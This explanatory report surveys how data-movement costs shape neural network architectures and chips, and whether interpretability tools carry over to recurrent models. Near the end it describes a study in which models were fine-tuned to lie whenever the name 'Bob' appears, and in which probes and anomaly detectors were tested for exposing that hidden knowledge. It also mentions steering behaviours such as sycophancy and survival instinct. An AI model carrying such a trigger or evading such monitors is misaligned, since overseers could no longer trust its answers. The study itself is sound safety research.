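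| Arrangement of the neurons | Average gain in accuracy on longer problems | Average gain in modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.4 points | 0.13 |
| Circle | 4.5 points | 0.03 |
| Flat grid | 5.6 points | 0.06 |
| Cube | 3.1 points | 0.10 |
| Layout of the Mosaic chip | 0.6 points | 0.11 |

Modularity measures how clearly the connections form separate clusters. The circle and the flat grid gained the most accuracy but the least modularity, so modularity doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. Béna also disabled individual clusters to see which instructions the networks then handled worse. The clusters were hardly more specialised than in the ordinary networks. Penalising distance seems to help training in some other way.

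The gains were larger when the network had to learn more instructions. The flat grid gained 9 points with 50 instructions, but its gain with 10 was too small to distinguish from chance. Mosaic, the only layout taken from real hardware, gained the least overall and lost 4 points with 10 instructions.

Béna's distance penalty applies only to connections between recurrent neurons, not to input or output connections. The network still reads each column through an attention layer that compares all its cells. The experiment therefore supports short wiring inside a recurrent memory, but it doesn't test a machine built entirely from short wires.

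### Networks of cells

A neural cellular automaton has no long connections to penalise. In Béna's version, each cell has a changing state, which does the computing, and a fixed state, which acts as its hardware and determines its role. The cells learned several matrix operations and could run a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Since neural networks consist largely of matrix operations, a cellular machine could in principle run a conventional model, though not necessarily efficiently. In a product of two n × n matrices, each output depends on a whole row and a whole column, so information has to cross about n cells, and the cells run their learned rule at every step. Google's TPU chips, which run transformers, already multiply matrices by passing numbers between neighbouring arithmetic units, without a learned rule.

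Béna also used a small transformer as the local rule for configuring a digital circuit, with attention only between gates that are wired together. The system learned to route around permanent faults and worked on larger circuits than it had trained on. A transformer with restricted attention can therefore be part of a cellular design.

### SpatialPC

Cellular networks normally learn by backpropagation, which isn't local. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) proposes a way to train a network using only messages between neighbours.

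To adjust its connections, a unit needs to know its credit, which is how much the final error would change if the unit's state changed. It can calculate this from the units that receive its output:

credit of v = b + Σ (effect of v on w) × (credit of w)

The sum covers every unit w that v sends signals to. The term b is the direct effect on the error, which is zero except at the output. Each round of messages carries credit one connection further back.

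In a row of 256 units, credit takes 255 rounds to get from the output to the first unit. Prada and colleagues fold the row back and forth until it fills a 16 × 16 grid. The path through all the units is still 255 connections long, but units from distant parts of it are now neighbours. Extra connections between these neighbours, always running from earlier to later in the path, provide shortcuts. In the layout they used for the experiments, every unit is at most 18 connections from the output.

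| Units | Longest path | Greatest distance from the output | Rounds used | Accuracy on handwritten digits after one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 91.7% |
| 64 | 63 | 10 | 16 | 92.3% |
| 256 | 255 | 18 | 32 | 92.8% |
| 65,536 | 65,535 | 258 | – | Not trained |

The distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of units. Prada and colleagues prove that no local method on a flat surface can improve on this rate, because of the same geometry that limits distances on a chip.

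All units in the network update together for a fixed number of rounds, about twice the square root of the number of units. Credit then travels through the same rounds in reverse. This gives the exact gradient for the computation just done, though each unit has to keep or recompute its earlier states. The change to a connection depends only on the activity at one end and the credit at the other.

The shorter delay requires more arithmetic because every unit updates in every round. The 256-unit network has 382 connections, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, so one round takes about 6.3 million multiply-adds. All 32 rounds take about 200 million, which is 32 times as many as a single pass through the units in order would take. A full training update takes 66 message steps instead of about 510, which cuts the delay about eightfold.

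With N units, the method cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about √N/2 and multiplies the arithmetic by 2√N. A network of 65,536 units would need 512 rounds, 128 times fewer than the full path, but 512 times as much arithmetic. This is worthwhile only if reducing waiting matters much more than reducing computation.

After 20 passes through the data, the 256-unit network got 97.64 per cent of handwritten digits right, against 97.55 per cent for a conventional 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. On small pictures of clothing, the 256-unit network scored 88.10 per cent and the conventional one 88.03 per cent. These tests are too easy to show much about depth, since 16 units did almost as well as 256 after one pass.

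Information can cross at most 31 connections in 32 rounds, so the trained network doesn't use its 255-step path. Prada and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the network's state towards the result of the full computation. This raised the similarity between the gradient and that of the full computation from 0.35 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, but accuracy barely changed. The experiments show that local training can work on a small network, but not that it can train a long computation quickly. Prada and colleagues have yet to measure the method on hardware with short wires.

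### Transformers with a spatial layout

*TopoLM* (2024) places the units of a language transformer on grids and, in every attention and feed-forward layer, rewards nearby units for responding in similar ways. The model reached a loss of 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the spatial reward, so its perplexity was about 12 per cent higher.

*TopoNets* (2025) extends a similar idea to vision transformers and reports better performance than earlier models with a brain-like layout. Its clearest figures are for ResNet-18, an image network that isn't a transformer. The spatial layout reduced ResNet-18's performance by 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier method. The larger ResNet-50 performed about as well with a spatial layout as ResNet-18 did without one.

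Neither method removes long wires. *TopoLM* uses similarity between responses as a convenient substitute for wiring length and keeps the model's dense matrices. A transformer can therefore be spatially ordered and keep most of its performance, but it might lose more if it had only short connections.

*Topoformer* (2025) comes closer to restricting the wiring. In one step, each unit draws on a neighbourhood of other units, and the neighbourhood's size had little effect on how well the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Attention itself worked best when it averaged over small neighbourhoods and poorly over large ones. Classifying reviews is much easier than generating text, but the result suggests that developers could try shortening some of a transformer's connections before replacing the architecture.

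### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the start-up Pathway, based on local interactions between neurons. In its biological form, neurons send signals through a network of connections. A connection grows stronger when activity in one neuron is followed by activity in the other, and these temporary strengths are the model's memory of the text.

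The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained works differently, so that it can run on GPUs. Each neuron produces a short message, the model adds up all the messages, and every neuron receives the same total. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons and messages of 256 numbers. Kosowski and colleagues call the interaction local because each neuron uses only its own state and the shared total. But the model has to collect that total from the whole network and send it back out. A transformer's feed-forward layer similarly compresses a wide vector before adding the result to the residual stream.

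The trained model is therefore better described as a recurrent model with linear attention than as a short-wired network. It is also looped, because all its layers share the same weights.

In Pathway's own tests, the model matched GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation at sizes from 10 million to one billion parameters, with the same training data. On translation, a variant with additional gates matched them at every size tested. However, the model can need more computation than a transformer of the same size. With ten layers that share weights, a simple implementation uses each weight about ten times per token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses each weight once. Only about 5 per cent of the neurons are active for any token, so hardware that can skip the inactive ones might avoid much of this work.

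Pathway (2026) later reported that an internal version of the Dragon Hatchling solved 97.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. The company acknowledges that its public code does not reproduce this result.

*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a successor with 150 million parameters solved 29.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The model had two attempts at each puzzle, and the calculated cost was $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway says that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, replicated the result, but the investor-data site Sacra lists him among the company's earlier backers, so the replication is not fully independent. The cost comparison also favours Pathway, which counts its own hardware time but may be comparing it with the prices other developers charge customers.

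Neither puzzle shows how the model would compare with a transformer on language. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, named memory, continual learning and reasoning, rather than wiring, as the problems the company wanted to solve in an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*.

### Limited wiring on a real wafer

BrainScaleS is a neuromorphic system, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses directly. It has 384 small chips on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across, with nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses. A shared line carries pulses from up to 64 neurons, and each pulse is labelled with the address of the neuron that sent it. Switches connect these lines to the circuits that feed the synapses, but the designers included only one in eight of the possible switches to save wiring.

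Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, tried to place random networks on the wafer. A network of 10,000 neurons with a 1 per cent chance of a connection between each pair needs about a million synapses, or 2 per cent of those available, but the software left out more than 10 per cent of the connections. With a 5 per cent chance, the network needs about 11 per cent of the available synapses, and the software left out more than a quarter of the connections.

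Most of the losses occurred where signals enter a chip's synapse array, not on the lines between chips. The software also contributed to the losses. Vogginger and Mayr calculated that the wafer should be able to hold the sparser network with almost no loss, and they expect a newer version of the software to do better. Random networks are also a hard case, because their connections have no local structure. A developer could instead train a network to fit the available wiring, as Béna tried with Mosaic.

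More flexible wiring takes up space. If each synapse could check the sender's full address, the wafer could hold larger networks without loss, but each synapse would need more circuitry. The designers of the next BrainScaleS chip made this change after moving to a manufacturing process with smaller components.

Sending pulses off the wafer is harder still. BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so it produces pulses 10,000 times faster. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports that each chip's off-wafer link can carry at most 25 million pulses per second. If all 512 neurons on a chip fired ten times per biological second, they would produce 51 million. Pulses that stay on the wafer don't use this link, but a network spread over several wafers would have to keep most of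 its traffic within each wafer.

### What brains show

The human brain, with about 80 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections, is the best evidence that a network with mostly short connections can use language. The need to limit wiring also helps explain how brains are organised. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks whose units have the positions of real brain regions. These networks predicted measured brain activity, but networks with no spatial layout or the wrong arrangement of regions did not.

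The networks formed their spatial structure early in training and lost part of it as they learned the task. This fits the finding in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* that brain wiring is longer than a purely local layout would need.

However, a long connection delays signals far more in a brain than on a chip. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second. By Dally's figure, a signal on a chip travels at 2,500 kilometres per second, at least 25,000 times as fast.

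A nerve fibre also takes up space and needs energy to stay alive even when it carries no signal. A chip can send many neurons' signals along the same wire in turn, as BrainScaleS does, so it doesn't need a separate wire for every connection. Brains also have to learn from the signals available at each synapse, while a developer can train a model on one machine and run it on another.

Brains store the strength of a connection at the synapse, where they use it, whereas GPUs fetch weights from separate memory. Chip designers can copy brains in this respect by storing weights next to the arithmetic units, and such a chip can still run a transformer.

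Kosowski and colleagues use their model, the Dragon Hatchling, to argue that the brain could reason by strengthening connections, as the model does. They argue from the model to the brain, so this gives no independent reason to expect the model to overtake transformers.

### The largest match with a transformer

Among these alternatives, the largest model to match a transformer on language is a Dragon Hatchling with one billion parameters, the largest that Pathway tested. According to Musk, the largest model that Colossus 2 was training in April had 10 trillion parameters, 10,000 times as many. The Dragon Hatchling also depends on a message shared by all its neurons. No network restricted to short wires appears to have matched a transformer at the one-billion-parameter scale. SpatialPC's largest trained network has about six million weights, and it matched a conventional image classifier.

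## What developers and chipmakers have built

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the architecture and sometimes explain why they chose it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the design of their leading models. The evidence on how developers respond to the cost of moving data therefore comes mainly from Chinese companies and Nvidia.

### How DeepSeek-V3 places its experts

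DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, with eight in each machine. Zhao and colleagues put the usable speed of the links inside a machine at about 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for each GPU's connection to other machines. Traffic to and from the model's experts uses both kinds of link heavily.

Each expert layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from. A group of eight machines holds them all, with 32 on each machine and four on each GPU. The router picks eight experts per token. If they are on eight different machines, the token's vector has to cross the slow network eight times. If several are on the same machine, the vector goes there once, and the faster internal links pass copies to the other GPUs. The time spent on the slow network is therefore

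network time = M × t

where M is the number of machines that hold the token's experts and t is the time needed to send its vector to one of them.

DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the router adds up the scores of the two best experts on each machine and keeps the four machines with the highest totals. It then picks the eight best experts on those machines. This halves the network time for a token whose experts would otherwise be on eight machines. Eight experts picked at random would be on 5.3 machines on average, so the typical saving is probably nearer a quarter.

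The cap can reduce quality. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such limits as an explicit trade between quality and communication, since the best expert for a token may be on a machine the router has excluded. If a token's eight best experts are on six machines, the router must replace the experts on two of those machines with lower-scoring ones. DeepSeek tested the cap's effect on accuracy in smaller models before the full training run.

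Nvidia cut the H800's internal links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism in training. But the export rules don't explain the cap on machines, because full-speed internal links would have made the network between machines even slower by comparison. The cap changed only the router, not attention or the residual stream.

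### DeepSeek-V4 removes the cap

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next generation, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and a smaller version, in which DeepSeek dropped the limit. New software divides the experts into waves. While the GPUs compute one wave, the network carries tokens for the next and results from the previous one. This overlap made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that lacks it.

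Communication adds no time if it finishes before the computation does. For each token and expert, the larger model does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the token's vector and d is the inner width of the expert. Dividing one by the other gives 2d, and d is 3,072, so the condition is

operations per second ÷ bytes per second over the link ≤ 6,144

An H800 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At full speed it would need a link of about 320 gigabytes per second, over six times the rated speed of its network card. The newer B200 can do about 4,500 trillion and would need about 730 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs, provides 900 gigabytes per second.

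DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance rather than keep adding bandwidth, because bandwidth beyond the threshold brings little benefit. This counts against the idea that communication between chips will increasingly limit transformers. Wider experts need even less bandwidth for the same amount of computation, because they do more arithmetic on each vector they receive.

DeepSeek-V4 makes a larger change to reduce memory traffic by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge much larger groups and read all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2 per cent of its size in a common configuration with eight key-value heads.

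The 70-billion-parameter transformer in the serving example above has that configuration and needs 328 gigabytes. The same reduction would leave about 6.6 gigabytes, compared with 82 gigabytes for a hybrid with ordinary full attention in one layer out of four. DeepSeek still calls the model a transformer, and no layer carries a recurrent state. A hybrid could also use similar compression in its attention layers.

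### How much full attention the hybrids keep

Several developers have replaced most of the attention layers in their models with recurrent layers. The shares below cover only the layers that move information between tokens. Nvidia counts each feed-forward layer as a separate layer, so it describes the larger Nemotron-H as having 10 attention layers out of 118.

| Model | Layers with full attention | Share | Other layers |
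|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) | 10 of 80 | 12.5% | Linear attention |
| Nemotron-H 56B (2025) | 10 of 64 | 16% | Mamba-2 |
| Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | 12 of 48 | 25% | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | One in four | 25% | KDA |
| MiniMax-M2 (October 2025) | All | 100% | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | 6 of 29 | 21% | Mamba-2 |

Alibaba has since used a hybrid for its flagship, Qwen4-Max. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network and activates 71 billion at a time, according to Deutscher's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (2026). It combines Gated DeltaNet, which reduces the hardware needed for long prompts, with sparse attention, which skips the parts of the text the model doesn't need. Alibaba later released a small model with the same combination, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts over a million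 tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Alibaba had tried the design in August in a preview model with 125 billion parameters. The preview used about a ninth as much training computation as an earlier model with 397 billion parameters and beat it on 8 of 14 tests, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a summary posted on the Korean PyTorch forum. But Alibaba had also changed the residual stream, the embeddings and the optimiser, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attention design contributed.

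The hybrids are the clearest case of data movement changing the architecture of large models, though memory traffic drove the change much more than the links between chips did.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax used full attention in one of every eight layers in Text-01 and its successor M1, then returned to it in every layer of M2. In a post about the decision, the company cited quality and software as reasons.

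At small scale, the hybrid had matched full attention on standard tests such as MMLU. Larger versions were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning, a problem the standard tests had missed. Such problems are hard to find early because a developer may need a large model and a lot of computation to see them.

MiniMax also found the software for linear attention immature. The method needs few operations, but without heavy optimisation memory traffic slows it even in training. Serving adds further complications:

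- **Shared openings.** Many requests start with the same long instructions, so servers store the cache for that text and reuse it. A KV cache can be cut at any token, but a recurrent state covers only the text up to the point where the server saved it.
- **Draft tokens.** A small model can propose several tokens for the large one to check together. After a wrong guess, a transformer deletes the last cache entries, while a recurrent model has to restore an earlier state.
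- **Low precision.** Rounding errors in a recurrent state can carry over into later updates, so it is harder to store in fewer bits.

MiniMax's experience is evidence against its particular hybrid more than against hybrids in general. Kimi Linear, released a few days after M2, has twice the share of full attention that MiniMax's hybrid had, and it uses the delta rule, which MiniMax's linear attention lacked. It did better than full attention on most tests in Moonshot AI's matched comparison.

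The software has also improved. TechNode lists support for Qwen4-35B-A3B in two widely used server programs and several for personal computers. MiniMax expected more efficient forms of attention to become worthwhile as texts grew longer. Its M4 model, launched in December 2026, accepts a million tokens, about five times as many as M2, so its designers had much more reason to save memory.

### GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers twice

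Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. It is a looped transformer made from an existing model, GLM-5. The model card, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token, and sparse attention of the kind DeepSeek developed. Unlike in full attention, each token reads only a selected part of the cache. The model has no recurrent layers.

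GLM-5.4 runs its first 26 layers once, layers 27 to 54 twice and its last 24 once, according to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. That makes 78 distinct layers, the same number that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists for the two preceding versions. Counting repeats, each token passes through 106 layers, which increases the arithmetic done in the layers by about 36 per cent.

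In Zhipu's early versions, activations grew from one pass to the next, so later layers received inputs unlike those in their training. To make the second pass work, the company added a gate that sets how much of the result to write back for each token and pass. After training, the first pass wrote little and the second wrote its full update.

The other problem was memory, since a separate cache for the second pass would have increased the total cache size by 36 per cent. Instead, the second pass reuses the entries that the first has already selected and keeps only a 128-token window of its own. With a million tokens of text, this adds about 0.005 per cent to the cache if all entries are the same size. Memory limits influenced the loop's design, but Zhipu added the loop because, in its view, large software projects and long chains of reasoning need extra computation per token more than extra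 stored knowledge.

The evidence for better performance comes from Zhipu's comparison of looped and ordinary versions of a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. The looped version scored higher on all five tests, with gains from 3.3 points on following instructions to 11.3 on competition mathematics. It also wrote 2 to 15 per cent fewer tokens. However, it was trained with about 10 per cent more computation than the ordinary version, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

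Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable in intelligence to models with two to three trillion parameters, but had published no benchmark scores by late November. In its documentation, the company reports that GLM-5.4 won 51.1 per cent of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 23.1 per cent, but doesn't describe the tasks. It hasn't released the weights but plans to after what it calls safety hardening.

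Other developers have adopted loops. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) notes that Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times, and *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (新智元, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as using recurrent depth. Zhipu is still making its models larger, and its management expects a successor with about three trillion parameters, according to *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (Faisal, 2026).

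### Faster links and larger chips

Chipmakers have meanwhile made communication cheaper for the transformers that developers already use. Zhao and colleagues estimate how much this could speed up DeepSeek-V3. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that each vector has about 7,000 numbers. A vector takes one byte per number on the way to an expert and two on the way back, and each token uses nine experts, including the shared one. Over the network that DeepSeek used, this takes

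(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

Two batches alternate, so each layer takes twice as long. The 61 layers together take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At the NVL72's 900 gigabytes per second, the limit rises to about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and leave out fixed delays, but the 18-fold improvement requires no change to the model.

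Nvidia connects the GPUs in an NVL72 with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to connect 384 processors across several racks. Huawei used it to serve DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, with one expert on each of 320 processor dies. Better links let Huawei spread this model's experts more widely.

Some machines already have the short-range wiring that cellular networks would need. In Google's TPU v4 clusters, each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and optical switches join blocks of 64 chips. Cerebras' wafer-sized processor has about 900,000 cores, each of which exchanges data with adjacent cores. Google trains transformers on its clusters, and Cerebras' customers run them on the wafers. Software divides a transformer's matrices so that most data moves between neighbouring chips or cores, and the wafer's 44 gigabytes of on-chip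 memory avoid much of the traffic to outside memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters needs four wafers to fit in on-chip memory.

### Training that synchronises rarely

Developers can also train one model at several distant sites. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a form of data parallelism in which each copy of the model trains alone for several hundred steps. The sites then average their copies' changes, a second optimiser applies the average to the shared model, and every site continues from the result. In the first experiments, which used eight copies of a small language model, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

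In Streaming DiLoCo (2025), sites synchronise only part of the model at a time and send the changes in 4-bit numbers. Public projects have used related methods over ordinary internet connections. Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters in 2024, and the Covenant project trained one with 72 billion in 2026. Covenant's run used about a trillion tokens and roughly 1/2,000 as much computation as GPT-6 Astra.

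DiLoCo trains an ordinary transformer and reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. In the Falcon-180B example above, the copies exchange 23 trillion numbers per step, while tensor parallelism exchanges 115 trillion. Synchronising every 500 steps would almost eliminate the traffic between copies but leave the tensor-parallel traffic unchanged, so total traffic would fall by only about 17 per cent. The reduction is still useful when the copies are in different cities, because the tensor-parallel traffic stays on fast links within each site.

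### Chips with fixed weights

The most specialised chips have a model's weights built in, so they don't need to fetch them. The start-up Taalas has built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into a chip called HC1. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HC1 generates about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. The paper also describes a proposal to encode weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires. The proposal's designers predict that such a chip would be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs.

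A chip with fixed weights would still need a KV cache to run a transformer, because the cache depends on each user's text. In the serving example above, the recurrent model's advantage was only about 3.3 times for one user with a million tokens of text, because both models had to read their weights. If the weights were built into the chip, the transformer would still move 328 gigabytes per token and the recurrent model 0.67, a 490-fold difference. Fixed-weight chips would therefore strengthen the case for using recurrent models on long texts, or for compressing the cache as DeepSeek does.

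Wright and colleagues go further and propose materials, such as structured glass, that carry out the whole computation as light passes through them. This could in principle also remove the traffic that attention causes. They support the idea with rough calculations and list major research problems, including how to train such a system.

A fixed-weight chip also ties its owner to one model. Wright and colleagues expect a new chip about once a year, as new models are released. A developer could change the architecture at each release, but only if the chip's designers could support the change in time.

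### Testing the hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had the main components of deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, once researchers had learned to train them on GPUs. Hooker compares a Google system that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012 with one that did the same task a year later using two cores and four GPUs.

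The successful designs of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. Gated DeltaNet and KDA turn a recurrence into large matrix products, and GLM-5.4 reuses layers that already run well. Rohan Anil, a former leader of Gemini's pretraining and co-founder of the start-up Core Automation, applies the same reasoning to future designs. He argues in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) that an architecture has no practical value if it is better in theory but runs inefficiently on real hardware.

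However, almost any successful design looks well matched to the hardware afterwards, because engineers spend years optimising it. A harder test is whether a design that suits the hardware badly can still win, and mixture-of-experts models are close to an example. They send small, irregular messages between many chips, which GPU clusters handled poorly, but developers adopted them because they saved so much arithmetic. DeepSeek first adapted the router and later the software, and Nvidia built racks whose links suit such models well. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh an initial mismatch with the hardware.

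Hooker also warned that specialised hardware makes it more expensive to try ideas that don't fit it. Chipmakers now design their products around transformers, so critics can argue that the transformer may have survived only because it suits the chips. Developers who wanted to test a cellular network at large scale would have to write their own software and use chips whose arithmetic units would be idle much of the time.

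This objection is strongest for cellular networks. Their absence among large models is weak evidence about how they would perform on hardware made for them. They seem to need more than short wiring, which TPU clusters and Cerebras wafers already have. The cores in those systems are still designed mainly for matrix arithmetic.

The objection is weaker for recurrent and looped models, because current chips are optimised for large matrix multiplications much more than for attention. Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and looped transformers use the same matrix units as an ordinary transformer. Alibaba could therefore put a recurrence into a 2.4-trillion-parameter model without a new kind of chip. Fixed-weight chips would keep attention in use, at least until their owners replaced the chips.

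In none of these cases did the cost of moving data lead a developer to abandon attention altogether.

| Case | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Slow links between machines | Altered: the experts for each token are on at most four machines |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Expert traffic and a large cache | Altered: compressed attention; new software made the cap on machines unnecessary |
| Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron hybrids | Cache size and memory traffic | Altered: recurrence replaced most attention layers |
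| MiniMax-M2 | Weak multi-step reasoning and immature software | Reversed: full attention in every layer |
| GLM-5.4 | Demand for more computation per token | Altered: 28 layers run twice, with a shared cache to save memory |
| NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384 | Traffic between experts | Better links for existing transformers |
| Cerebras wafers | Traffic to outside memory | A larger chip that runs existing transformers |
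| DiLoCo | Slow links between sites | A new training method for the same model |
| Taalas HC1 | Fetching weights from memory | A chip built for one transformer |

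## Transformer interpretability tools tried on other models

Hybrids and looped models keep much of the transformer's structure, and even Mamba, which has no attention, has a residual stream. Researchers can therefore test part of the stranding claim now by running transformer tools on these models and checking which tools stop working.

### What each tool relies on

A linear probe needs a vector at a known place in the network and labelled examples. Steering also needs a vector, and the later layers have to respond sensibly when a researcher adds something to it. The usual recipe is

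steering vector = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The logit lens shows which token a model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the residual stream h at some layer and applies the model's own final steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

early scores = W_U × norm(h)

The logit lens works only if the vector halfway through the network uses roughly the same coordinates as the vector at the end. The tuned lens tolerates some drift in the coordinates because it first corrects each layer's vector with a learned linear map. Both lenses need a direct route from the middle of the network to the vocabulary.

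A sparse autoencoder needs many samples of the same vector, and its features are useful only if the model represents concepts as directions that add up. In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from one run into another and measures how much the answer changes, so the two runs need matching parts.

ROME, a weight-editing method, treats one weight matrix as a lookup table from keys to values. It makes a small change to the matrix so that one key returns a new value. In a transformer, it usually edits the matrix that reduces the vector's dimension at the end of a feed-forward layer.

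Two other tools depend on attention itself. A head circuit describes which attention heads read from which tokens and what they copy. The attribution graphs that Anthropic's researchers built in 2025 fix the attention patterns at their values for one prompt, so the influence of one feature on another is a sum of linear paths, but the graphs don't show why a head attended to a particular token. In Mamba, a researcher could fix the factors that control how the state fades and what it takes in, which would make the recurrence linear too. None of the transfer studies below tried this.

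### Steering, lenses and probes

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) reports the broadest test on recurrent models. It compares a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with transformers of similar size, BTLM and Llama 2.

They first tried steering on two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and survival instinct. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on several behaviours. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some kinds of steering, but more consistently.

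Recurrent models can also be steered in a new place, their state. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for RWKV's state from the difference between an instruction to use French and an instruction to write in English. When they added it once, just before the answer, the model wrote a story about dogs in French. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token, but a change to the state can persist without being repeated. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering one of them.

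The lenses worked largely unchanged, because Mamba and RWKV add each layer's output to a residual stream, as transformers do. The tuned lens's next-token predictions improved with each layer, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score possible next tokens.

The test most relevant to safety was whether probes could recover knowledge that a model doesn't reveal in its answers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered truthfully, and then tested the probes on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would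 score 0.5.

| Method | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Detecting unusual activations, with the first probe | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Unlike the other rows, the last one measures whether a detector can tell the Bob questions from the Alice ones. Mamba matched or beat BTLM with all eight probing methods and did worse with all six detectors. These differences are small and come from only one pair of models, so they may have nothing to do with architecture. The probes also worked on Mamba, but a probe that ranks a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time would be a weak safeguard in either model.

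Sparse autoencoders have also worked on other models, at least when researchers apply them to the residual stream. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared features in Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens and found no systematic difference. By the study's measure, 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features were near the upper end of the similarity scale, though a figure that high may result from the measure as much as from real similarity between the models. *Towards Universality* (2024) also found most features similar in Mamba and a transformer, but cautions that autoencoders recover only some of a model's features, and the ones they miss may differ more.

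The recurrent state is harder to decompose because it is usually a matrix. A 128 × 128 state has 16,384 entries in each head, often more than the whole residual vector. Sparse autoencoders needed a new version to cover the recurrent state, which replaces the KV cache, and *WriteSAE* (2026) introduces one.

### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied activation patching to Mamba-2.8B. They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and on the same words with Pelé as the subject. They then copied single values from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and calculated

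effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". If it is 80 per cent in the Jordan run, 10 per cent in the Pelé run and 45 per cent after patching, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, the places that mattered most in Mamba were the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. In a transformer, however, the feed-forward layers matter mainly at the last token of the subject, and no part of Mamba specialises in that way.

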